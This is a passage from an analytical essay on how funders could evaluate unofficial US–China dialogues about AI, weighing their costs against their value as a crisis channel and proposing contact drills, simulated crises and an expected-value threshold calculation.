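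A dialogue can waste officials' time. An interviewee in the Yemen and Syria study described overlapping initiatives "with the same faces, bombarding the mediator". If 12 AI dialogues each brief the same dozen officials after every session, the officials may stop listening to all of them.

A small chance of harm can outweigh a session's benefits. Suppose a session raises the chance of an agreement worth $100 million by two percentage points, but also has a 1% chance of creating false reassurance that costs $300 million. The expected gain is $2 million and the expected loss is $3 million, so the session does more harm than good on average. These figures are invented, and a funder may think 1% is far too high, but the funder needs some estimate of the harm before calling the session a good investment.

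### The case against judging by policy results

Some supporters of dialogues would object to using the incident line as a test. They see a dialogue as a way to keep a channel open for a crisis, which can be valuable even in a year when nobody needs it. Sheehan makes a related argument about US–China engagement in general. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and thinks the main benefits are safer systems in both countries and a better idea of what the other side is doing.

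A comparison of policy texts would have missed the 2020 episode that Founders Pledge describes, in which Chinese fears of an American attack reached the Pentagon partly through unofficial contacts. Judging dialogues by policy changes could also make them worse, since conveners would choose proposals that governments were about to adopt anyway and spend less time on relationships.

The incident line weakens the argument a little, because in principle the governments now have an official way to warn each other. But the Chinese side didn't connect the American call on the Defense Telephone Link in 2023, so a backup channel could still be valuable.

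Supporters can't use the argument to avoid evaluation, because a channel that nobody has used may not work. An evaluator can test it with drills. At a random time about six months after the last session, the evaluator asks an American participant to reach a Chinese counterpart and get an answer to a harmless question, such as the date of a public conference. Both must agree beforehand, so that an unexpected message doesn't put anyone at risk. If 14 of 20 attempts get an answer within a day, the success rate is 70%, although with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Repeating the drill after a year without meetings would show how quickly the contacts weaken. Experts who have never attended should try the same drill, because an email from a well-known stranger might work nearly as well.

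Once a message reaches a friend, the friend must get it to an official, who must believe it. A simulated crisis can test those steps. The evaluator would randomly divide former officials into teams, give some teams a contact from the dialogue and the others only official channels, and compare how often the two groups misread the other side. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has already used war games, so the idea wouldn't be strange to participants.

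The drills also supply a number for the insurance argument. Suppose that 70% of participants can reach their counterparts, half of those counterparts can get a message to an official within a day, and officials act on 40% of such messages. The channel then works 14% of the time. Suppose also that a serious crisis starts in one year out of twenty, and that a working channel lowers the chance of disaster in a crisis by one percentage point. If two sessions a year cost $400,000, the dialogue pays for itself when a disaster would cost more than

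$$\frac{\$400{,}000}{0.05 \times 0.14 \times 0.01} \approx \$5.7 \text{ billion}$$

A war between the United States and China would cost far more than that threshold, so a dialogue could be worth funding even if it never influenced policy. If the drills found that only 10% of participants could reach their counterparts, the threshold would rise to $40 billion, still less than the cost of a war.

But the same calculation would justify almost any cheap channel, so a funder also has to ask whether a cheaper one would do. If contacts stay at 70% when the dialogue meets once a year, the second session adds nothing as insurance, and its $200,000 cost needs another justification. A convener who relies on the crisis argument should also say in advance what would count against it, such as participants being unable to reach their counterparts within two days or to name an official they would call.
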